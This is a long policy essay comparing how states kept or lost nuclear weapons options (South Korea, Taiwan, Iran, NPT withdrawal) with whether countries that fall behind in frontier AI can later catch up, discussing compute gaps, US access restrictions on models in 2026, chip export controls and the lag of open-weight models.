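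Ford would accept some withdrawals. He doubts that anyone could in good conscience tell Poland, Japan or Taiwan to sacrifice itself for non-proliferation if American guarantees had collapsed and it faced invasion by a nuclear-armed neighbour. He wants like-minded governments to agree on sanctions for violators and for states whose withdrawal threatens others. Since he considers justified withdrawals extremely rare, his main remedy is to keep alliances strong enough that no ally needs to leave.

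Governments cannot even agree on whether North Korea is still a member of the NPT. Ford describes how officials at treaty conferences kept its name plate behind the chairman's desk, because displaying it would have implied that the country was still a member and discarding it would have implied that it had legally left. Leaving therefore carries no fixed penalties, and the consequences for a state depend on which powers object and what they are prepared to do.

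### Taiwan and South Korea

The most dangerous objection to an American ally's weapons programme came from Washington. South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, started a programme in the early 1970s, after the United States had withdrawn one of its two infantry divisions from the country. His government negotiated to buy a reprocessing plant from France. India's nuclear test in 1974, which used plutonium from a reactor supplied for peaceful purposes, made American officials look harder at such purchases.

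The United States could put pressure on almost every part of South Korea's plan. South Korea depended on American troops, wanted American finance for its power reactors, and bought equipment from countries that the United States could also pressure. Levite and Dalton write that the United States threatened to withdraw its protection if South Korean leaders persisted. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and cancelled the French plant early in 1976.

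Taiwan held out longer. It had begun nuclear research for military purposes after China's first test in 1964, and it bought a research reactor from Canada of the same general type as the one India used. According to Levite and Dalton, Taiwanese officials said explicitly that they wanted to reach the threshold, though not necessarily to build a weapon. They therefore wanted the kind of option that the treaty's negotiators had been willing to tolerate.

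The United States would not let Taiwan keep a nuclear way back. In 1976 and 1977 it made Taiwan dismantle its reprocessing work and promise not to reprocess fuel. Some of the work resumed quietly in the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States, and Washington used what it knew to make Taiwan shut down the research reactor and end the programme. The United States no longer had a defence treaty or formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan by then, but Taiwan still relied on it for arms and reactor fuel, which gave Washington enough leverage.

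Washington was more lenient with Japan and consented to its reprocessing that same year, partly because Japan had a large, open civil programme and no known weapons project, whereas the other two governments had scientists working on weapons in secret. Beijing might also have gone to war over a Taiwanese bomb. Even so, Japan's reserve depended on American permission as well as on its own plants, and a different decision in Washington could have made it much smaller.

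Neither government lost everything when it gave way. South Korea kept its alliance, and its nuclear industry became one of the world's largest. Some expertise survived too. In 2004 Seoul told the IAEA that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000. But a government that builds a hedge in case its ally abandons it can give the ally a reason to do so, and the ally is usually well placed to find out about the hedge.

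### Iran

Iran had no American guarantee to lose, and it went much further. In its last calculation before the attacks of June 2025, the IAEA put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent at about 440 kilograms, according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), an AFP report. That amount contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity. The uranium would have needed further enrichment to reach the 90 percent usual in weapons, but most of the enrichment work was already done. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, pointed out that no other state without nuclear weapons was enriching uranium to that level.

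Some Iranian officials advertised how far the country's nuclear programme had come. In February 2024 Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, compared a bomb to a car and said Iran had made the engine and the gearbox, each for its own purpose. Levite and Dalton explain that a threshold state can use such hints to warn that it will build a weapon if anyone attacks it, and so try to get some of the protection of a nuclear arsenal without having one.

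For a long time nobody attacked Iran's main nuclear plants, even after Iran passed the red line of 20 percent enrichment that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had drawn in 2012. The warning may have contributed to this restraint. But Levite and Dalton describe a more general reluctance among governments to use force against a threshold state, because a strike might delay a programme by only a few years and persuade its leaders to finish the bomb. Israel had other reasons to wait, including doubts about how much damage it could do.

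The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025, and Israel attacked the next day, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026). The United States joined the twelve-day war that followed. Levite and Dalton think Israel struck once it had apparently concluded that Iran was moving past the threshold towards a weapon. If so, the last stage of the way back was the most dangerous, because waiting then began to look riskier to Israel than attacking.

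A second, broader war began on 28 February 2026, when Israel and the United States attacked Iran and hit nuclear sites among many other targets. So the threat to build a bomb had not protected Iran, even after the first attack gave it strong reason to carry out the threat. Levite and Dalton suggest that Iran's leaders may now reasonably conclude that stopping short of a weapon left the country exposed, especially when they compare it with North Korea.

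The attacks have not clearly removed Iran's option. The IAEA has had no access to the main sites since June 2025 and does not know what happened to the 440 kilograms of enriched uranium. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law later that month. Outsiders can no longer confidently estimate a breakout time because they do not know how much usable uranium Iran can recover or how many working centrifuges it has left. If the stock survived, a small hidden plant might be enough to finish enriching it. But Iran would have to build or run that plant under intense surveillance by two countries that have already bombed it twice.

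On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The reason, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), was Iran's failure to cooperate with a long investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. It was the first such referral in twenty years. Russia and China voted against it, and both can veto sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the resolution "an exercise in futility". Iran's foreign ministry denied any breach and, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), blamed the dispute over access on the American and Israeli attacks.

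Russia and China could shield Iran from the Security Council, much as China had once shielded North Korea, but they did not stop the bombing. Diplomatic protection helped North Korea more because its enemies were also afraid to attack it.

### The bills to leave the treaty

Iran has not left the NPT, but members of its parliament have been drafting bills to withdraw since the attacks. On 13 November, Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported an intense debate in Iranian society and among those in power. The day before, the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, had called on the authorities to discuss withdrawal and review defence doctrine.

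On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, the chairman of parliament's national security committee, said that bills had been drafted and registered, and that parliament would pass one urgently once the state had decided to leave. The Russian state agency TASS reported his remarks in *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. Late in November the foreign ministry's spokesman said that the ministry had received no such decision and that Iran still considered itself bound by the treaty. Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* adds that there was no information that Iran had sent formal notice. The bills were therefore proposals awaiting a decision by the leadership, and the three-month notice period had not begun.

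One argument against the bills concerns timing more than attachment to the treaty. In September 2026 Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, who sits on the same committee, said Iran should leave only once it already had a nuclear weapon, because even announcing or debating an exit could do the country additional harm. Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026) reports his remarks alongside those of a colleague who had just submitted an urgent bill.

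The legal way back has a weakness. Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is written for a state that gives three months' notice, explains its reasons and then rearms. Opponents therefore have at least three months to act, and perhaps much longer, since the state still has to make a working weapon. A government that expects an attack will want to build the weapon before giving notice, which means breaking the treaty in secret. North Korea avoided most of the notice period by arguing in 2003 that only one day remained from the notice it had suspended in 1993, and it could rely on its artillery to deter an attack for the rest of the time it was exposed.

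### Statistical studies of whether latency protects a state

North Korea and Iran are extreme cases, and political scientists have looked for a more general pattern. Rivals might leave a latent state alone because an attack could provoke it into arming, because it could build a bomb during a long war and retaliate later, or because they suspect it already has one. But the same capability could also invite sanctions or a preventive strike.

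In their 2015 article *Almost Nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach compiled a data set of enrichment and reprocessing plants from 1939 to 2012 and counted 31 countries that had this capacity at some point. Their preliminary analysis suggested that latent states were less likely to become targets in militarised disputes, which range from threats of force to fighting. They presented this mainly to show how the data could be used.

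Mehta and Whitlark were less favourable in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), finding little sign that latency delivers the protection its advocates expect and stressing that it can bring outside pressure. Fuhrmann returned to the question in *Influence Without Arms* (2024) and accepted parts of both findings. He argues that latency can strengthen deterrence and increase a state's influence, but can also provoke conflict and arms races. The outcome depends largely on restraint, because rivals have reason to leave things as they are if a state holds the capability without pursuing a weapon, but reason to strike first if it seems to be racing for a bomb.

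The two studies can disagree without either being mistaken, partly because "latent" covers very different capabilities. No enemy would expect a country that can make only a few grams of fissile material to retaliate with a bomb. An analysis that pools such a country with Japan will tend to show a weaker effect than one that separates them.

The studies also measure different outcomes. If a state faces fewer military threats but more sanctions, one study would record a benefit and another a burden. South Korea in the 1970s would count as a success if the test were whether it avoided attack, but not if it were whether the country could keep its nuclear programme.

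A harder problem is that states do not acquire latency at random. The rivalries and alliances that Whitlark and Mehta later linked to latency also affect how often a state is attacked. States with enduring rivals get into more disputes anyway, so latency could reduce their danger and still appear to be associated with conflict. Alliances bias the comparison in the other direction, since a powerful ally, rather than latency, may be keeping attackers away. Researchers can control for both, but they can't fully separate these influences from the effect of latency with only about thirty countries, several of which had latency only briefly.

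So the average effect of latency is uncertain, and that average may not matter much for a particular government. Fuhrmann's condition fits the best-known cases better than any average does. Japan combined a large capability with visible restraint, and nobody attacked or sanctioned it. Iran enriched uranium far beyond any obvious civil need and was bombed. But Japan also had an American guarantee, while Iran had Israel and the United States as enemies, so these two cases are not enough to establish which difference was decisive.

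### What governments are doing now

Several American allies have begun to reconsider their position because they fear Washington will withdraw its protection. Most of this is still talk. Levite and Dalton report that many South Korean politicians and some former officials want nuclear latency, and say openly that they mean the ability to make weapons. The South Korean government makes its case in terms of fuel supply and nuclear waste. In November 2025 the United States said it supported a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, subject to American law and the two countries' existing nuclear agreement. This was a considerable change after half a century of refusal, but it did not authorise any plant. The open talk of weapons could make the necessary consent harder to get.

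Japan's prime minister announced in 2025 that her government would reassess the country's three non-nuclear principles, which are not to possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them onto Japanese territory. Levite and Dalton report that the review was still under way in July 2026 and had aroused domestic opposition. Much of the discussion has concerned the third principle. Relaxing it would make it easier to admit American weapons, but it would not bring a Japanese bomb any closer, since Japan already has the plants. It might, however, weaken the political taboo against building one.

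Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, has called for a security strategy "based on nuclear potential". Poland has neither an enrichment plant nor a reprocessing plant, so for now it has little to hedge with, and its more realistic choices involve sharing an ally's weapons. Finland has gone furthest in law. In June 2026 its parliament removed a categorical ban on nuclear weapons from the nuclear energy act. The change gives Finland more freedom within NATO, but it does not provide fissile material or release Finland from the NPT.

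Only South Korea's plan would create a substantial new way back, and it depends on permission from the ally whose reliability is in doubt.

### The conditions for a usable option

The comparison with AI should start from what states needed in practice to reverse a renunciation. They needed plants or enough material, and people who knew how to use them. North Korea restarted its programme within weeks because the 1994 deal had left its equipment intact. A state also has to keep paying to maintain its plants and expertise, and one without a civil nuclear industry must find another way to fund them.

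The state must also get through the period between deciding to build a weapon and having one that others fear. Estimates of breakout time leave out the enemy's response. North Korea took almost four years to get through this period, longer than the notice the treaty requires. Iran has been attacked twice without getting through it, and had less time than its stock of uranium suggested. Being technically close to a weapon helps only if the state can hide the work, protect it, or deter an attack by other means.

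For an ally or a client, the patron's consent could matter more than either. Washington used its influence over South Korea's and Taiwan's security, finance and fuel supply to end their programmes before they had much to lose. Japan kept its capability because Washington agreed to it. A state with no patron escapes this veto but faces sanctions and military threats without protection. North Korea accepted extreme isolation and poverty for its people, which few governments that answer to voters could do.

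Most governments that benefited from a nuclear option never used it. Sweden had bargained with its option while it was still undecided, and Levite and Dalton give Italy as another example. In the 1950s Italy drew American attention to a joint weapons project with France and Germany, and it eventually gave the project up in exchange for a part in NATO's nuclear sharing arrangements. To make such a bargain, a government had to convince the other side that it could build a weapon and that it would stop if the terms were good enough. The other side also had to care enough about the outcome to offer something. Even then, the value of the bargain depended on the other side's promises. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in 1994 in return for assurances that turned out to be weak.

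## The case that falling behind in frontier AI is permanent

A state can keep a nuclear option for decades, but several writers on AI think a state that falls behind the frontier has no similar option. They expect the leaders to pull away faster and faster, so each year of waiting would make catching up more expensive, until no government could realistically attempt it.

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, gives the fullest version of this view in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*. He starts from a fear common among people who work in AI in San Francisco, that automation will trap ordinary workers in a "permanent underclass". He thinks the greater risk is to citizens of the 193 countries that, by his count, have no frontier developer. Americans would be the first to benefit from any redistribution because they elect the government that can tax and regulate the developers, a protection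 that citizens of those countries lack.

### What the argument assumes

Leicht assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI progress continues or accelerates, that American frontier developers collect most of the economic gains, and that AI eventually dominates both the economy and statecraft. Power would then go to whoever can deploy the best models most effectively, and he asks what would follow for everyone else. A reader who expects progress to stall has no reason to accept his conclusion.

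His argument also depends on the newest models remaining much more useful than models a few months older, and he is less sure of this. He expects it partly because the companies that imitate the leaders are falling behind in funding and chips, and Chinese firms seem to be moving away from publishing their models openly. His other reason is that in cyber-defence or financial trading, how good a model needs to be depends on how good the opponent's AI is.

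In *The AI Divide*, a Foreign Affairs essay, Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) apply the argument to "middle powers" such as France, India and the United Kingdom, which have capable governments and large economies but cannot build frontier models alone. They write that in earlier technological revolutions, countries away from the frontier could adopt new capabilities gradually and catch up, whereas AI could lock them into dependence. But they do not think lasting marginalisation is inevitable, and expect the outcome to depend on how much better frontier models are than the second-best and whether imitators can keep following about a year behind.

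Others make similar claims with fewer qualifications. Gideon Rachman's Straits Times column *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) warns that American and Chinese dominance of AI will worsen the problems of smaller countries that are already dangerously dependent. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* makes the strongest claim, that if the best AI also improves AI fastest, the leader's advantage can only grow.

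These writers do not all mean the same thing by falling behind. Leicht thinks middle powers could not catch up as developers even in a free and fair market, so he regards that route as more or less closed already. He warns against a worse outcome, in which a state also shuts out American models, or loses access to them, and so cannot use frontier AI either. A state could choose not to build frontier models and still avoid this outcome. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, even argue that middle powers can lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

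### Models that help build models

Frontier developers build their next models with their own coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software with little supervision. In an interview recorded in June 2026, Leicht told Reed (2026) that coding agents already make up much of these companies' talent. He imagined a European laboratory that hires American researchers and gives them all the compute they want, but cannot give them Codex or Claude Code, the agents sold by OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers would work much more slowly. Their former employers would be using better, unreleased agents, so the gap would widen.

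This is an example of recursive self-improvement, but the condition in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* is demanding. Progress also depends on experiments that take time and chips, and faster coding does little to shorten them. A follower that can buy the leader's agents speeds up too, and the leader's advantage then comes only from the difference between the agents it sells and those it keeps to itself. Leicht's imaginary laboratory falls so far behind because it has lost access to both.

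### Revenue, compute and the size of the gap

Winter-Levy and Leicht describe a "virtuous circle" in which compute lets a company train better models, better models attract more users and revenue, and the revenue pays for more compute. They write that the United States and China control 90 percent of the world's computing power. *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, gives about the same share for supercomputing capacity. That figure is more plausible, because phones and office computers are spread much more widely than supercomputers.

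The gap in money is just as wide. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites a Stanford estimate that private AI investment in the United States was nearly $286 billion in 2025, more than 23 times China's $12.4 billion, although the Chinese figure leaves out much of the state's spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together expect to make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven large AI data centres. It offered up to €10 billion of public money and hopes private investors will add at least €20 billion. The combined €30 billion is about a twentieth of what the five American companies expect to invest in 2026.

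Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robots and industry, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, according to Brookings. In the interview with Reed, Leicht roughly guessed that building a frontier model outside the United States would take about three million of Nvidia's previous-generation chips. Noetra isn't trying to build a frontier model, but the comparison suggests how far a serious national project is from the frontier.

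The gap is large, but these figures don't show that the virtuous circle produced it. The five companies were already making large profits from advertising, software, cloud services or retail, and those profits help pay for the data centres. Some of the gap therefore reflects wealth that other rich countries also have and could choose to spend. The number of models a country produces also isn't proportional to investment. Brookings reports a South Korean ministry's count of 59 notable models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea, so China produced more than half as many as the United States with far less private investment.

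The cost of entering frontier AI is rising. Leicht put the cost of an allied frontier project at around $500 billion over four years, and Reed expects every six months of delay to add about $100 billion. At that rate, the cost would double in two and a half years. Reed's figure is an educated guess, but a state that delays building a bomb faces no comparable increase.

### Users, researchers and capital

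Leicht also expects data from users to help the leaders improve their products and so win more users. Neither he nor the Foreign Affairs essay measures how much this helps. The leaders have the users, and they learn about misuse from them. Anthropic, for example, kept customers' data from Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, for 30 days to study attempts to get round the safeguards. But a company could learn a lot about misuse without its models becoming much more capable.

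If an advantage in data does compound, the country that benefits in robotics and other physical industries may not be the one that leads in chatbots and coding. Brookings considers the operating records of Japanese factories a strategic asset that others could not easily replicate. China has about two million industrial robots at work, roughly 4.5 times as many as Japan.

Researchers go where the compute and salaries are. Winter-Levy and Leicht write that the United States and China employ 70 percent of the world's top machine-learning researchers. Tugendhat and Ahlberg write in *The Two Empires of AI* that an independent AI capability requires elite researchers, energy and deep financing, and they think only those two countries have enough of all three. The Gulf states have money and energy but lack the researchers. Britain had the researchers, but Google bought Britain's leading AI company,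 DeepMind, in 2014. DeepMind still works in London, but Tugendhat and Ahlberg point out that it would be subject to American export controls in a crisis.

A late entrant would find the concentration of researchers hard to reverse, because researchers want colleagues and compute as well as a salary. But they can move, and some of DeepMind's staff founded or joined companies elsewhere after it was sold. Concentration is a reason to expect a follower to stay behind, but it would take a further argument to show that the gap will widen each year.

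### Why protection worked for Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Leicht expects a strategy of "protect-and-reenter" to fail. Under this strategy, a government hoping to catch up later would shield its own AI companies from American competition, let them grow, and reopen the market once they were strong.

He thinks protection would spread. A government might begin by requiring ministries to buy domestic models, then put up barriers against foreign ones. Companies that had to use inferior AI would become less competitive, much as expensive energy has hurt manufacturers in many countries, and would need protection themselves. As protection covered more of the economy, removing it would become more painful. Latin American governments tried to insulate their economies in the 1970s, and in his view they quickly failed. South Korea and Taiwan succeeded because they designed their protection for a return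 to world markets.

Leicht also argues that Japan and South Korea could withstand temporary isolation because their economies were growing faster than the world economy they would later rejoin. They had room to catch up, favourable demographics and a great deal of ambition. Many middle powers now have ageing populations and little appetite for disruption, while people in the American AI industry talk as if 5 percent annual growth were the minimum.

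A hypothetical economy with half the outside world's productivity would catch up in about fifteen years if its productivity grew 8 percent a year while the world's grew 3 percent. An economy that started at 90 percent of the world's level and grew 1.5 percent a year while the world grew 5 percent would fall to about 64 percent within ten years. The second economy's government would find it much harder to return than if it had never put up the barriers.

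Leicht's comparison has a weakness, though, because being behind does not in itself rule out rapid growth. It made rapid growth possible in Japan and South Korea, which could copy proven methods. A country that spent ten years on the periphery would again have such methods to copy, and could grow faster for that reason, although its population would still be ageing and the frontier might be moving too fast for it to catch up.

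The East Asian economies also imported foreign machines and licensed foreign technology while they protected their own industries. Their companies sold abroad, so they had to meet foreign standards. A country that builds no frontier models but uses foreign ones freely has more in common with those economies than with the sealed economy Leicht describes. Whether it could repeat their success depends partly on whether the leaders in AI let it buy and copy their technology.

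### A leader can refuse access

Leicht gives three reasons why American developers and their government might restrict access to the best models. Rivals could copy them through distillation, criminals or hostile states could misuse them, and there may not be enough computing capacity to serve everyone. All three are reasons to favour trusted customers, especially American ones.

A leader can exclude its followers from frontier AI without improving any faster than they do. A government can impose or lift exclusion with a single order. Exclusion also hurts users much more than losing a supplier normally would because, as Winter-Levy and Leicht put it, AI capabilities "cannot be stockpiled". Most users reach a frontier model through the developer's servers, so they have nothing left if the developer cuts them off. Japan, by contrast, would still have its stored plutonium if foreign supplies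 stopped.

The point doesn't hold for open-weight models, although they usually trail the frontier. Some governments are also paying for domestic data centres that can run foreign models. Winter-Levy and Leicht think this gives them more control over their data but leaves them dependent, since a model falls behind without updates and the chips need replacing.

### What happened in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities. The company at first thought it too dangerous to release (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). It gave selected partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Leicht, the first list included no foreign firms or governments, and when Anthropic wanted to add users, Washington intervened, citing security and a shortage of compute. By late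 May, by his account, a few American companies had a two-month head start. Leicht calls the April model Mythos 5, but that is the name of its successor, which Anthropic offered in June to those who already had the preview (MacRumors, *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model*, 2026).

OpenAI also limited who could use its cybersecurity model. Leicht calls this model Daybreak, whereas ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, describes Daybreak as a consortium similar to Glasswing. Up to that point, the two companies had decided for themselves who got access.

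Leicht also reports an executive order that gives the US government exclusive access to frontier models for up to 30 days before their public release. On its own, this would put every other user at most a month behind the government.

Foreign access widened briefly in June. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie paper by Winter-Levy, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil (2026), describes how Anthropic extended Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more safeguards, to the general public.

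Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own staff. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough, so it disabled the models for everyone. It understood that the government was worried about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. Anthropic considered the method minor and said it was not needed with other public models. A note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

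Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that in late June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June it lifted the controls, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The company promised to let federal authorities test future models before release. The administration had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, but later dropped that restriction. According to ChinaTechNews, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC in July that the administration was now deciding which companies could use the newest models, though a White House official denied that it approves private releases.

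The June episode is weaker evidence of a policy of exclusion than it appears. The government gave a security reason, American customers also lost access, and when access to Mythos resumed, it was limited to Americans for only about a week. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch, so at least one ally already had some experience with it.

Foreign governments learned how little warning they would get before losing access to frontier models. A state leaving the NPT must give three months' notice, whereas Anthropic's customers lost the models on the evening the order came. Winter-Levy and Leicht observed in February that few hospitals, power grids or armed forces depended on frontier AI. A similar order would do more damage once more of them do.

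### Chip export controls

A state shut out of American models would probably need American chips to build its own. Since October 2022, American companies have generally needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Washington has not applied these controls consistently. In 2025 it imposed a licence requirement on the H20, a chip Nvidia sold to China, and later reversed the decision.

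Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in other countries' data centres. On 15 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule to prevent this. BIS (2026) presents it as bringing remote use into line with the existing controls on physical shipments. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), a supplier would need a licence to send chips to any data centre that gives companies based in China, Macau or 21 other listed countries more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. That is a tiny fraction of what a frontier project needs.

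The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which are not its main target but which the government considers likely places for diversion. It makes an exception for chips going to American companies that meet reporting requirements, so an American company could build a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one could. The rule formally rescinds the broader AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced. As of 18 November the new rule had not taken effect because the government had yet to publish it in the Federal Register, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

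Most middle powers can still buy American chips, but it is less certain that they could buy enough to compete. Leicht told Reed that a government frightened by what users might do with Fable would be unlikely to supply chips for a European version it could not control. That is conjecture, but it fits what happened in the 1970s, when Washington let South Korea have power reactors but pressed it to give up reprocessing.

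Refusing access also hurts the leader. Foreign customers provide some of the revenue and data that are supposed to make its lead grow, and those it turns away will look for other suppliers. The two halves of the case for permanence therefore conflict, because selling abroad gives the leader more money to spend on compute but also helps its followers.

### Growing gaps and steady lags

Of these mechanisms, AI models that help build better models offer the strongest case for a permanent lead, because they could lengthen the lag itself. For that to happen, the leader's private agents must speed up research much more than the agents available to followers do. When such a lead would keep growing is a question for formal modelling.

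A follower can stay the same length of time behind a leader even as the spending gap between them grows. Suppose a leader spends $100 billion on compute and a follower spends $50 billion, and both double their spending every year. The gap grows from $50 billion to $100 billion and then $200 billion, but the follower always spends what the leader spent a year earlier. The gap becomes permanent in a stronger sense if the leader's spending grows at a faster rate or the follower runs out of money, because the lag then lengthens. Leicht expects the imitators' funding to fall short, and the investment figures make that plausible for most countries, though less clearly for China.

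The evidence on users and researchers supports little more than a steady lag. Delayed releases also imply a steady lag, since a state that always gets models two months late stays two months behind. A complete refusal to supply models works only as long as the leader can enforce it and nobody else offers a comparable model.

A steady lag could still do lasting damage. Leicht told Reed that a few months' lead in discovering a new material might hardly matter if a factory needed 24 months to make anything from it. But a company that discovers things first can patent them, and if manufacturing becomes faster, it can test and improve its product several times before a rival starts. In such industries, the leader might take most of the profits even if the follower never falls further behind technically.

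Winter-Levy and his co-authors reduce much of this to two variables: the speed of progress and the "frontier premium" (the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives). When progress is fast and the premium is large, they expect a "Chokepoint World" in which the United States has the means and motive to restrict access. Leicht's premises roughly match this case. If the premium is small, a state loses much less by waiting. Governments have to decide before they know which case they face, and the paper warns that those that wait for certainty may act too late.

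Leicht's argument is more cautious than his title suggests. He writes of a "near-permanent" loss of influence, and of a disadvantage so entrenched that returning all at once would be painful, but he does not say that returning would be impossible.

### Whether relative decline is the harm

Leicht expects people on the periphery to keep getting richer and healthier at about the pace of the past two centuries, while the countries with frontier AI advance much faster. The periphery's exports would buy a shrinking share of the world economy, but a country whose share halves while the world economy quadruples can still buy twice as much as before. He admits that this might seem acceptable, but attributes that to a failure to imagine how good life at the centre could become.

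Some of what he describes is an absolute loss compared with what the country could have had. If frontier AI leads to a cure for a cancer and the cure reaches the periphery ten years late, people there die in the meantime, however much their incomes have risen. He compares such a country to an eighteenth-century society that shuts out the Industrial Revolution and later discovers it has missed mass-produced penicillin. How much is lost depends on how quickly the benefits spread, and he expects some to reach the periphery eventually.

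The country could also become too weak to protect what it has. In the same comparison, the society's wooden warships meet steel-hulled steamships. Even if the country's living standards rise, a neighbour whose armed forces have improved much more could take its territory or dictate terms to it. This is the most serious harm in the argument, because here a relative decline can cause an absolute one. It is also the harm that depends most on politics. Many rich countries are already far weaker than the United States and live with that comfortably enough, partly because they have alliances, although the record of nuclear guarantees suggests they should not take those alliances for granted.

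Leicht's account is less consistent about ordinary economic harm. He says that countries without frontier AI may suffer its risks, including crime and cheap foreign competition, without getting its benefits, but he also says that their absolute prospects remain stable or even good. Both could be true of different countries. The first is more likely for a poor country, and UNU's *The Algorithm Divide* argues that such countries could lose any means of entering world trade because comparative advantage is collapsing. Comparative advantage depends on what each country does relatively well, so it does not disappear when a rival becomes better at everything. But a poor country's exports may sell for much less, which could leave it worse off in absolute terms.

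UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) draws a parallel with the nineteenth century. In 1800 incomes barely differed between regions, but by 1900 the industrial powers were far richer and their people lived much longer. Japan was one of the countries that later caught up, but it took most of a century.

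## The case that late entrants can catch up

Catching up in AI has so far been much quicker. Companies with far less money and compute than the leaders have usually matched the leaders' models within a year, sometimes within a few months. Several of these companies publish their models' weights, so even a state that has built no models of its own can use theirs.

Optimism about catching up peaked in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). In Arena's broader text ranking, K3 finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40 percent less. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, along with a technical report and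 key parts of its training infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one capabilities index. On this index, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and by four months between January and May 2026.

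For each day of the later period, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Because benchmark scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times from resampled scores. It counted an open model as level with an older leader if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations, a test that is generous to open models. If Epoch had required the open model to have the higher central estimate, the average lag would have been six months.

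Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger still. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. The leading companies also don't always release their best models, so outsiders can't include those in the comparison.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a clear case of the first problem. On the benchmarks the Chinese company DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 Pro model was roughly level with American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) ran nine benchmarks it had chosen in advance, two of them with unpublished tasks, and found that V4 Pro performed closer to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

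*How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, also found that open models trailed closed ones by months across 17 benchmarks. It recorded when a closed model first reached each score, usually at intervals of five percentage points, and how many months later an open model matched it. The recent lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, and it had been growing since January 2025. Some testers run open models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults could make the models look worse than they are. The analysis also relied partly on an AI model to judge which data points to include, though the authors overruled some of its choices.

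A government using an open-weight model for its own work should expect a lag closer to the longer estimates, because its problems, like the private benchmarks, are ones the developer could not train for.

### The lag in cybersecurity

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking ability on 70 narrow tasks, each covering a particular skill, and on "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks that a model has to attack in many steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, performed about as well on the narrow tasks as a closed model from four months earlier. On the ranges, it matched a closed model from almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

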